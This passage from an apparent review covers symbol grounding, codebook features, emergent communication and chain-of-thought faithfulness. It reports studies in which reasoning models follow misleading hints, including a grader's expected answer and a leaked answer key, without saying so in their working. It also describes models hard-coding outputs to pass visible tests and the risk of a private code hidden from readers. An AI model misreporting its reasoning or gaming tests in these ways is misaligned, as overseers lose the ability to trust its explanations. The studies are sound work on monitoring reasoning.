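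Reconstruction also needs no labels. A second network has to redraw the input from the symbols, so the first network can't give a 2 and a 5 the same symbol without making the drawing worse. But it can still swap their symbols, because the second network can learn to draw a 5 for the symbol "2". This probably explains why reconstruction alone didn't help with the even and odd pairs. Reconstruction is also impractical for street photographs, where the symbols describe only a small part of what has to be drawn. Rewarding the network for using all symbols about equally often ("varied symbols" in the table) likewise discourages merging digits but doesn't determine which symbol belongs to which digit.

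Training on sums and products together worked very well, but a second task helps only if it rules out misreadings that the first allows. In the two-example training set above, a network that also learned whether the first digit is larger than the second could still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Products rule out more misreadings, since a sum of 9 and a product of 20 leave only the digits 4 and 5. They do not show which image is which, so the data must also contain one of the digits in another pair. Every additional task needs its own answers, and outside arithmetic it is often unclear which task would help. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) similarly reports that background knowledge about how concepts relate improved results only when it resolved an ambiguity that the answers had left.

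A few labels can be enough for a network to learn the intended symbols. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026), the network is given one labelled image of each symbol, along with altered copies of it. The network turns each new image into a vector and reads the image as a 7 if that vector is closest to the labelled 7's vector. On even and odd pairs, it read 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for a similar method without labelled images.

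On their second task, deciding whether a four-by-four Sudoku board is valid, the share rose from 32% to 99%. The labels were necessary for this task because Sudoku rules treat all digits alike, so each of the $4! = 24$ ways of naming four digits gives the same verdict on every board. The method depends on examples of the same symbol looking alike, as handwritten digits do. Marconato and colleagues list both this method and ordinary symbol labels among the remedies that have failed to prevent shortcuts in driving scenes.

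If a shortcut can't be removed, a model can at least assign low confidence to the affected symbols. One method, BEARS, trains five to ten networks to fit the same answers with symbols that differ as much as possible between networks. In the driving task, one network may take pedestrians for red lights and another may do the reverse, while both recognise green lights. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights and high confidence for green lights. Users can then see which steps to distrust and developers which symbols to label first.

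A single network usually can't represent this uncertainty. Suppose the exclusive-or network receives a 1 and a 0. It should give the readings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ a probability of one half each. But if it assigns probabilities to the two bits independently, making each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 also gives $(1,1)$ a probability of one quarter, which leads to the wrong answer.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, avoid this by averaging the finished output. Let $G$ be the set of relabellings that change no answer. They replace the model's probabilities with

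$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} p(g^{-1} c \mid x).$$

For exclusive-or, $G$ contains the swap and the relabelling that changes nothing. A model that was certain of $(1,0)$ now assigns probability one half to each of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and its answers stay the same. A reader can learn only that the bits differ from this output, which was already clear from the answer. On shortcut benchmarks with handwritten digits, the reported confidence matched the accuracy of the symbols better than an ensemble's did, using only one network. The calculation is exact only if the relabellings are symmetries of the data.

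### SATNet and the labels in the Sudoku boards

SATNet seemed to show that a network could learn both the symbols and the rules. Wang, Donti and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as a layer that learns logical constraints from examples by gradient descent. In their visual Sudoku task, one network read images of handwritten digits on a partly filled nine-by-nine board, and the SATNet layer filled in the rest. The system solved 63.2% of new boards, apparently without being trained on labels for the digit images.

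Chang, Flokas and Lipson found in 2020 that the system had learned to read digits from labels in its training data. The target for each board was the complete solution, including the cells that already contained an image. The error on those cells compared the network's reading of each image directly with the correct digit. When the researchers removed these cells from the training signal, the system solved no boards.

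A year later, Topan, Rolnick and Si restored the performance without leaked labels. They first grouped images that looked alike, then used the solutions for the blank cells to name the groups. If a row shows eight different groups and the solution for its blank cell is 7, the missing group must be the 7s. This worked because the data contained enough information to name the digits, which is not true of a task whose only answers are "valid" and "invalid".

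### Entailment from phrase to phrase

*Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a more favourable case, a system that applies fixed rules to natural language inference. The system splits both sentences into phrases and matches phrases with similar meanings. A network then assigns each matched pair probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality. The training labels give only the relation between the whole sentences.

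The rules follow common sense. One sentence entails another if all its phrases entail their counterparts, and contradicts it if any phrase does. It is neutral if some phrase is neutral and none contradicts. With probabilities $e_k$, $c_k$ and $n_k$ for the $k$-th of $K$ pairs, the scores are

$$E = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} e_k\Big)^{1/K}, \qquad C = \max_k c_k, \qquad N = \max_k n_k \cdot (1 - C),$$

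which the system divides by their total. Suppose the sentences are "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and "A man is playing a piano on stage". The men and the stages match, with $e = 0.9$ and $c = n = 0.05$, while the instruments have $e = 0.1$, $c = 0.8$ and $n = 0.1$. Then $E$ is about 0.43, $C$ is 0.8 and $N$ is 0.02, so the system answers "contradiction", and a reader can see that the instruments are the reason.

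These labels should keep their meaning because they meet the same condition that makes addition safe. If all phrase pairs have the same relation, the sentences have that relation too, just as two copies of a digit $d$ always add up to $2d$. A network that swapped "entailment" and "contradiction" would therefore get such sentences wrong. One version of the system also encodes each phrase separately, so the label of one phrase cannot easily carry the answer for the whole sentence. Another version adds context from the full sentence, which improves the answers but makes such leakage possible.

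The sentence label does not show which phrase is responsible for a contradiction, so the network has to learn this from many sentences in which similar phrases recur. Wu and colleagues found that its phrase labels matched those of human annotators better than the labels of earlier systems that reason over phrases. The system was less accurate on whole sentences than the best end-to-end networks, partly because some relations between sentences do not follow from their phrases one by one.

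## Codes whose meaning the network chooses

The rules of addition limit what a digit network's symbols can mean, even when nobody labels them. Other networks use discrete codes with no labels or rules to limit their meaning. The designers choose the number of codes, and training determines what each one does. A code known only as number 2543 can't be mislabeled, unlike the animal classifier's outputs, but a reader has to work out its meaning from where it appears and what it changes.

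### Replacing a vector with its nearest code

Vector quantisation replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. Suppose a codebook has the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a network produces the vector (0.9, 0.3). Its squared distances from the three entries are

$$0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.10, \qquad 0.9^2 + 0.7^2 = 1.30, \qquad 0.1^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.50.$$

The entry (1, 0) is nearest, so the next layer receives (1, 0). The vector (0.7, 0.2) also becomes (1, 0), so small differences between vectors can't carry hidden information the way the decimals of the "black wings" score could. A choice among 10,000 codes conveys at most $\log_2 10{,}000$, or about 13.3 bits, whereas a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers takes up 16,384 bits.

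Developers usually train these networks with a straight-through method, in which the backward pass treats the vector as unchanged. A penalty on the distance between each vector and its codebook entry keeps the two close.

### Codebooks inside a language model

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted codebooks into transformers, the standard networks for language, and trained the transformers further to adapt to them. In a transformer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and MLP blocks process each word's vector on its own. Each codebook replaces the output of a head or block with the sum of the $k$ codes closest to it in direction. With $k = 2$, the vector (0.9, 0.3) above would become (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1).

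The largest codebook model had 410 million parameters and 384 attention heads, each of which could output only the sum of eight codes. All information from earlier words had to pass through these codes, although the current word's own vector also continued along a continuous path. The model correctly predicted 46.7% of tokens in Wikipedia articles, compared with 50.5% without codebooks. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters scored about the same, at 46.8%. With 64 codes per head instead of eight, the larger model's accuracy was 48.4%.

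The clearest evidence about what codes mean comes from artificial sequences. Tamkin and colleagues defined a machine with 100 numbered states, each of which can lead to ten others. A small transformer predicts the next digit in sequences of state numbers, such as 18-00-39. When each codebook could use only one code at a time, many codes came to represent particular states. One code, for example, appeared on the 0 of state 40. These codes identified their states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons at the same recall. When the researchers replaced the MLP codes with those of another state, the predictions shifted almost entirely to match that state.

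These codes had a clear meaning and affected the output as expected, but the model that used them performed poorly. Only 63.7% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 96.8% without codebooks. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised the figure to 95.8%, but the researchers examined the codes only in the version that allowed one at a time.

For ordinary text, Tamkin and colleagues did not measure what share of codes people can interpret. They list codes for months, names starting with B and years in the 2000s. Codes also detected such patterns better than the best neurons did, but the researchers tested only codes that already seemed to have a simple meaning. In their summary for the Stanford AI Lab, they acknowledge that many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance. Some meanings are also easy to miss. A code for fighting appeared on the word "the" rather than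 on "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the model stores information in neighbouring words.

Switching codes had a strong effect on text too. The larger model normally mentioned football in 7.5% of its texts. The researchers picked out heads with a football code and, at every word, substituted it for one of the eight codes each head would have used. This raised the share to 47.5%, and replacing all eight raised it to 95%. With all eight replaced, a text beginning "The war was fought" turned to an American football league. The codes clearly can influence the topic, but the 95% figure is weak evidence of what normally determines it, because a head's eight codes are always different in normal use.

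### Languages invented for a game

Two networks can also invent codes to communicate with each other. In a game designed by Lazaridou and colleagues in 2017, a sender network sees two photographs and sends a single symbol to indicate which one is the target. The receiver sees the same photographs in random order and picks one. Both networks are trained with REINFORCE and receive a reward if the choice is right. The two photographs always show different kinds of object, so one might expect the networks to develop a symbol for beavers and another for bayonets.

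Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated the game with 463 kinds of object and 100 symbols. They measured how similar each network's internal vectors were for every pair of photographs. The two networks' similarities had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but only 0.33 with those of the input vectors. The input vectors came from a vision network trained to recognise objects. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

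The researchers then replaced the photographs with random numbers. The networks still chose the right item 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Switching the target to the other item in a pair changed the sender's preferred symbol in more than 99% of cases. The symbols therefore seem to express a comparison, such as "the one with more of this property", so the same symbol could refer to a beaver in one pair and a bayonet in another.

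In a harder version, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so they could not rely on details of a shared image. Only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded. The best run scored 83% on new photographs and 87% on random numbers.

The networks' success on random numbers shows that they could succeed without messages about recognisable things, even though the receiver could identify the target only from the message. Some symbols may still have been associated with kinds of object. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) adds that most such experiments use a fixed vision network, so their findings concern how messages relate to that network's output, not how communication would shape the networks' own vision.

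### Written working compressed into codes

Language models answer mathematical questions better if they write out their working, but this takes many tokens. Discrete Latent Reasoning, which Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, introduced in June, compresses the working into a few codes:

1. Software turns about a million written solutions into images of text, and a vision network converts each image into a short series of vectors $h_i$.
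2. Each vector becomes one of 10,000 codes. With codebook entries $c_k$ and a little random noise $\epsilon_i$, which spreads use over more of the codebook, the chosen code is
$$a_i = \arg\min_{k}\ \lVert h_i + \epsilon_i - c_k \rVert.$$
3. A decoder learns to reconstruct the written solution from the codes.
4. A language model learns to read a question, write the codes for its solution, and then write the answer. Reinforcement learning improves it further.

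On a standard set of school mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion parameters used 6.5 codes on average and got 63.3% of the answers right. The same base model scored 81.2% when it wrote out its working in about 127 tokens, and 26.2% with no working.

The decoder turns the codes back into readable text. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find how many metres he runs in a week. The decoded text correctly calculates 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, but gives the distances in miles. In another problem, Eliza's wages appear as Ethan's. In a third, two people share nine pizzas of ten slices each, and the text divides 90 by 2 but gives 45 as the number of people at the party.

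Chang and colleagues consider such errors inconsequential because the arithmetic is right. In another case the arithmetic is wrong too. The question is when a lemon tree starts to earn money if it costs $90 to plant and grows over two million lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The decoded text multiplies 90 by 1.5 and the result by 12. The model's answer, one year, is correct but doesn't follow from these steps. Chang and colleagues blame the decoder for the wrong numbers. But the model may never have done the right calculation, since such a tree obviously pays for itself in its first year.

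The decoder reconstructs the text and must supply much of the wording itself. It does not see the question, and the six or seven codes carry about 86 bits, roughly what a computer needs to store eleven letters. It fills in the rest from the solutions it learned to reproduce. It is trained to match a written solution, not to describe how the language model uses the codes, and the developers block its gradients from reaching the language model. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, calls this the attribution problem: when a trained text generator describes a network's internal state, nobody can tell how much of the description comes from the generator itself.

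Reinforcement learning ties the decoded text somewhat more closely to performance. A separate language model receives the question and the decoded text, and the system earns an extra reward if that model answers correctly. Removing this reward lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 59.6%. However, the separate model can sometimes answer from the question alone, so the system may earn the reward even when the text is poor.

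### Codes that contain the working but do not affect the answer

In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether the answer depends on the hidden steps and whether those steps contain valid reasoning about the problem. In Discrete Latent Reasoning, the model still has access to the question when it generates the answer, so information from the question can reach the answer without passing through the codes.

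The researchers tested whether answers depended on the steps by replacing the steps with those from another problem, deleting them, or removing the question while keeping the steps. They examined what the steps contained by decoding them into text and counting how many calculations from the correct solution appeared. They compared Discrete Latent Reasoning, before reinforcement learning, with two systems that use continuous vectors, Render-of-Thought and their own CALR. All figures are percentages.

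| | Render-of-Thought | Discrete Latent Reasoning | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unchanged | 43.0 | 53.0 | 64.3 |
| Accuracy, steps from another problem | 42.0 | 53.0 | 1.4 |
| Accuracy, steps deleted | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy, question removed | 2.0 | 1.0 | 61.9 |
| Calculations found, same problem | 1 | 53 | 74 |
| Calculations found, different problem | 1 | 13 | 7 |

The discrete codes contained information about the problem, since the decoded text matched 53% of the calculations in the solution to the same problem and only 13% of those in the solution to a different problem. The decoder couldn't have produced this match on its own, because it had no access to the question. But the model hardly used the codes to answer. Deleting them changed accuracy by two percentage points, or six of the 300 problems. A reader therefore couldn't learn much about how the model reached its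 answers by checking the decoded steps.

Learning to write the codes may still have helped. Even with its codes deleted, the model scored much higher than the 26.2% that Chang and colleagues report for training on answers alone, although the two figures come from different sets of problems. Similarly, RULER's templates improved its paraphrases mostly through training.

Wei and colleagues trained their own copy of the discrete system and did not test the version with reinforcement learning, which may depend more on its codes. When Chang and colleagues cut off that version's codes after the fourth, its average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 12.4 points. This could mean that the answers depend on the missing codes, but the interruption itself may also have lowered accuracy. Replacing the codes with those from another problem would help separate these explanations.

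CALR's answers, by contrast, depended heavily on the content of its steps. During training, a separate network had to produce the answer from the steps without seeing the question, so the steps had to carry the necessary information. Training also required a decoder to recover the written working from the same steps. CALR's steps are continuous vectors, so discrete codes were not needed to make the answers depend on the steps or to make the working recoverable. Hiding the question from the answering network during training probably mattered more than whether the steps were discrete.

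### Whether codes are easier to study than vectors

Liu argues that discrete codes are useful even before anyone knows their meaning. If two video clips receive the same code, this suggests they are alike in some way, which researchers can test with ordinary statistics. Liu attached a codebook of eight codes to a video network without changing the network, and compared clips of different actions. The frequencies of the codes differed reliably between actions, but the codes carried at most 0.117 bits of information about the action, compared with the 1 bit needed to tell two equally common actions apart. Liu accepts that a code "has no intrinsic meaning" and that these tests do not establish one.

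Tamkin and colleagues make a stronger case for codes over vectors. A neuron's activation of 0.52 could mean that a feature is weakly present or that the network is unsure about it, and low activations can carry information that nobody notices. A code is either on or off, so researchers can collect every passage in which it appears and look for a common pattern. This makes a code's meaning easier to find, but a code may not have a single meaning. In the state machine, some codes covered several states that led to similar predictions, and others had no discernible pattern.

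The number of codes also limits how much a person can check. With 10,000 codes for each of 384 heads, the larger language model has 3.84 million codes, though many may never appear, and 3,072 are active at every token. A researcher could list all the active codes, but nobody could read that list as an explanation of one predicted word. Switching is not unique to codes either, since Wei and colleagues exchanged continuous vectors between problems in the same way. The practical advantage of discrete codes is mainly that researchers can list and count them, which helps them form a hypothesis about a code that they still need to test.

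Developers can avoid the search if they know the right steps in advance. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, trained a transformer to calculate values that depend on one another, using arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 23. The network repeats the same layers, and between repetitions its internal state passes through a discrete bottleneck. Training supervises these states with the correct intermediate values, so developers know from the start what the states mean. The network learned from problems with up to 32 values and then solved problems several times larger without error. However, someone must supply the correct steps, as with the labels for a concept bottleneck model.

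## Written reasoning as the only route to the answer

A language model's written working, called a chain of thought, is already in words, so it needs no decoder, unlike a list of learned codes. It resembles the intermediate steps that Liu and colleagues wanted, because it consists of discrete symbols between the question and the answer, but it breaks their rule against direct paths. A language model computes each token from all the text before it, so its answer can depend directly on the question. For a question $q$, working $c$ and answer $a$, the model computes $p(a \mid q, c)$, whereas a bottleneck would require $p(a \mid c)$.

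*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar et al., 2023) gives an example in which a model's answer does not follow from its written working. John has 13 Lego sets and sells some for $15 each. He buys eight video games at $20 each and has $5 left, and the question is how many sets he still has. He must have earned $165, so he sold 11 sets and kept two. In its working, the model assumes that he sold all 13 sets for $195, then adds the $5 to get $200. It then answers 0, which fits that assumption, but no line of the working derives it.

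Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Sufficiency: $H(a \mid c)$ is low, meaning that someone who reads only the working has little doubt about the answer.
- Completeness: $I(q; a \mid c) \approx 0$, meaning that the question reveals nothing more about the answer once the working is known.
- Necessity: changing the working changes the answer.

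Completeness fails when something in the question sways the answer and the working leaves it out. Researchers can create such cases on purpose.

### Hints that the working leaves out

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models (language models trained to write long working before they answer). Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong option. If the answer moved to that option, another language model judged whether the working openly relied on the hint. One hint only changed the order of the options, so Young left it out of this count. The table shows the other five.

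| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option before | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Data attached to the question list it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and model size explained little of the difference.

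These percentages depend heavily on the method. When Young searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other language models, the overall figure was 82.6%, and for one model it rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. Nobody checked a sample by hand. The wording of the hints also affects the figures. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. Omissions were common in the studies, but the estimated rates differ.

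*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to testing written reasoning by whether it mentions a hint, because the reasoning can reflect a hint's influence without naming it, or mention a hint that played no part. For example, a model swayed by a hint that a professor favors one option might give genuine arguments for that option. A reader could check those arguments but would not learn why the model had looked for them.

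People who see only the final reply learn even less. Many reasoning models write their working in a separate block before a shorter reply to the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the working contained words related to the hint but the reply did not. In another 11.8%, neither text mentioned the hint.

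Omissions also occur without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether the Ajay River (in India) is south of the Salar de Arizaro (a salt flat in Argentina) and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to the first question, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered "no" to the second, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered "no" in 99% of its attempts at the first question and 63% of its attempts at the second.

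The share of pairs with such a systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended working to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. These rates are much lower than the rates of unacknowledged hints, but the two are not comparable because Young counted only answers that a hint had already changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs and required a model to contradict itself consistently over ten attempts at each question. They acknowledge that the contradictions might arise because rewording a question leads the model to recall different facts. They think a hidden preference for "yes" or "no" is more likely, partly because they could detect it in the model's internal vectors before the working began.

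### Answers settled before the working ends

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a test of whether a model settles on its answer before it finishes its written reasoning. The test cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and has the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the second half did not affect it.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the answer after every reasoning step. In several families of reasoning models, it typically jumped to a high, stable value, often within a single step and well before the end. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% and hardly affected accuracy. The steps after the jump explain nothing about the answer, even if they look like careful checks, but the steps before it may still matter.

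Models seem to settle easy questions earliest. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, simple classifiers could predict the final answer from a model's internal vectors long before the text revealed it. On harder questions, the answer emerged in the text and the vectors together. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict whether a model would use a tool before it wrote the first word of its reasoning. Pushing the vectors toward the opposite decision changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often then justified the new decision.

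Predicting a model's answer early does not prove that the model has settled on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that, in calculations that involve carrying digits, the models' own preferred answer changed considerably during the working and usually became stably correct only near the end.

### Markovian training

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, close the direct path by removing the question. The name comes from Markov processes, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The method works as follows:

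1. The model reads the question and writes its working, up to a fixed length.
2. The program deletes the question.
3. The same model predicts the answer from the working alone.

If $u_\theta$ is the model as the writer of the working and $\pi_\theta$ is the same model as its reader, the whole system computes

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{c} \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\, u_\theta(c \mid q).$$

This is the formula for a discrete latent variable, with a text in place of $z$, and training again has to rely on samples. The reward for a sampled text compares it with the working $c'$ of a frozen copy of the original model:

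$$R_\theta = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid c) - \ln \pi'(a \mid c').$$

Here $a$ is the correct answer and $\pi'$ is the frozen copy acting as a reader. If the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy gives it 0.2, the reward is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Unlike a reward of 1 or 0, this reward also increases when a correct answer goes from very unlikely to somewhat likely, so the model can learn from written reasoning that does not yet lead to the right answer.

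The reward depends on the parameters because the same model reads the text. The gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R_\theta] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta\, \nabla_\theta \ln u_\theta(c \mid q) + \nabla_\theta R_\theta\big].$$

The first part is REINFORCE, and the second improves the model as a reader. In practice, the algorithm samples several texts for each question and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each. These texts share a frozen baseline, so it cancels out. The baseline gives the reward a meaningful zero but does not affect which texts training makes more likely.

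Because the writer and the reader are the same network, they could develop a private code, like the selector that kept "the" from positive reviews. Viteri and colleagues therefore add a penalty,

$$0.1 \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(u_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,u'(\cdot \mid q)\big),$$

which grows as the model's writing drifts away from what the original model $u'$ would write. It makes ordinary sentences the cheapest way to pass on an answer. It is not a guarantee, since text can carry information that its readers do not see.

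Training changed the written working of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters. One task was to add 15 numbers, starting with 1, 47 and 35. The original model used up its space on general advice, such as adding the numbers in groups. The trained model wrote a series of sums that anyone can check, beginning "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83", and reached the correct total, 761.

### Accuracy without the question

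For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second model in the same way but let it keep the question while answering. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school mathematics problems, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Before training | Question removed | Question kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
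| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |

Removing the question cut accuracy by 6.2 points on GSM8K and 13.2 on MMLU. The other differences are within the margin of error. The large loss on MMLU is not surprising, because the working has to include everything relevant from the question and its four options in at most 150 tokens. The original model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, so some of the improvement over it probably came from learning to state a usable answer within the limit. The method failed in one case, where a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, got almost none of the long sums right, although its score on GSM8K rose from 13.0% to 71.6%.

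### Damaged and borrowed working

Viteri and colleagues tested how much the answers depended on the working by damaging it. They deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut text from the beginning or end, affecting between 20% and 100% of the working. On ARC-Challenge, the model without the question lost an average of 25.0 points more accuracy than the model that kept it. The difference was 11.2 points on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU.

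The design explains much of this, because removing all the working leaves one model with no information about the problem and the other with the whole question. The long sums are more informative. Replacing a fifth of the characters there made both models get about half of their previously correct answers wrong, and the model that kept the question was slightly more sensitive, by 1.5 points. A model can therefore depend on its working even when it still has the question, if the task is too hard to do without the working.

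The researchers also gave Llama's written reasoning on GSM8K to three other models. As Llama's training progressed, its reasoning made the correct answer more probable for all three, including GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2 could not decipher a sophisticated code, so the reasoning must convey its content in ordinary language. This is good evidence against a private code but weaker evidence that the steps matter, because the reasoning in the published examples ends by stating the answer. A model given "The answer is 761" can copy the number without using the 14 additions before it.

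### Informative and faithful working

Viteri and colleagues claim only that the working is informative, meaning that it is enough to predict the answer, not that it is faithful. In principle, the model could find the answer while reading the question and then write working that supports it. The second stage would depend on the text just as much, and accuracy, the damage tests and transfer to other models could all give the same results.

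They consider this unlikely for hard problems. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation per token, so it may be unable to finish a long calculation while reading the question. Writing out the steps gives it more tokens to compute with. This argument is convincing for sums of 15 numbers, which the original model almost never got right, but less convincing for MMLU, where *Reasoning Theater* found that models often reach the answer early.

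The bottleneck also does not guarantee that one step follows from another, only that the answer comes from the text as a whole. The program does not delete the question until the working is complete, so the model can consult it while writing every token. The sentence that states the result may therefore draw directly on the question and not depend on the sentences before it.

Jia and colleagues tried a milder restriction. During training, they blocked the direct connections from the question to the answer, or stopped gradients from strengthening them, but they left the model unrestricted in normal use. In one task, the model could solve an arithmetic problem or rely on a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. In another, it could repair a faulty program or hard-code the outputs needed to pass the visible tests. Models trained with these restrictions described such shortcuts more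 openly in their written reasoning than models trained normally.

Their measurements also show that how openly a model acknowledges a hint can differ from how much it depends on its written reasoning. When hints changed the models' answers, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the written reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's answers less than those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Jia and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the measure and prefer a gradient-based one, which ranks Qwen3-8B as more dependent on its reasoning. But a model might also report a hint honestly in written reasoning that it hardly needs.

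### Programs that a solver executes

Lyu and colleagues avoid the problem of the last line by not letting the language model calculate the answer. In their method, Faithful CoT, the model translates the question into a program with comments in plain English, and an ordinary interpreter or other solver runs the program. One question says that Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time to shingle a house, and that Rob takes two hours. The program is:

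`minutes_rob = 2 * 60`
`minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40`

The interpreter returns 280. With an ordinary chain of thought, the same model answered 120 because it failed to convert the hours into minutes and made an arithmetic mistake.

With Codex, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, the method scored 72.3% on GSM8K, compared with 63.3% for an ordinary chain of thought. When the model had to predict the result of its program without the solver, accuracy fell by 50.8 points. Programs were poorly suited to some questions, such as those in StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Accuracy there was 63.0% with programs and 72.5% with an ordinary chain of thought, partly because Codex made many syntax errors in Datalog, the logic language used for those questions.

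The calculation follows exactly from the program, which may not represent the question correctly. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system for logic puzzles, states that the reasoning is faithful as long as the problem is formulated correctly. More precisely, when the formulation is wrong, the program still explains the answer, but that answer is to a different question.

The language model also supplies facts when it translates a question into a program. To decide whether an apple sinks in water, the program compares two densities that the model supplied from memory, and the solver compares them correctly whether or not they are true. Among programs that had led to correct answers, crowd workers judged over 90% correct for mathematics problems, but only 66.7% entirely correct for StrategyQA. One program correctly concluded that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success,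 but it relied on the claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. A wrong argument has a good chance of reaching the right answer to a yes-or-no question, as with the spurious programs for tables.

The interpreter ignores the English comments, and nothing forces them to match the code. When Lyu and colleagues removed the comments, accuracy hardly changed on three of four datasets. The comments make the program easier to follow, but a reader who can't read code and relies on them sees only a description of the calculation.

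### Whether people can find the errors

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people check solutions to GSM8K problems. Most of the solutions contained one planted error, and participants had to find the faulty step. With plain text, they succeeded 73.5% of the time. An interface that showed the text one step at a time, with matching colours for the same quantities, raised this to 80.6%. A version laid out like a program reached 82.5%, and a diagram of the steps reached 85.6%. The researchers drew on 450 faulty solutions and only 50 correct ones, so the study provides little evidence about how often people reject good reasoning.

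Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured such false alarms. Their 50 participants read short solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. With a plain chain of thought, they located 95.5% of the planted errors and wrongly criticised 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the solution began with a plan, they located 57.1% of the errors and criticised 19.2% of the correct solutions, although more people preferred this format (26%) than the plain one (22%). When the solution broke the problem into smaller questions, they located 90.5% of the errors and criticised 20.8% of the correct solutions. Each participant judged each format only once, so the differences in false alarms reflect the judgments of a few people.

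The two studies changed different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether structure helps. Zhou and colleagues kept the content of the solution and made it easier to navigate. Lim and colleagues compared solutions that GPT-5 wrote under different instructions, so the texts themselves differed.

Both experiments used solutions of only a few steps. In *Lie to Me*, the typical length of a model's reasoning ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens across the 12 models. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a participant who found an error in a 97-step solution using software that marked suspicious steps and traced how each depended on earlier ones. Without such help, people would probably do much worse on long texts than these experiments suggest.

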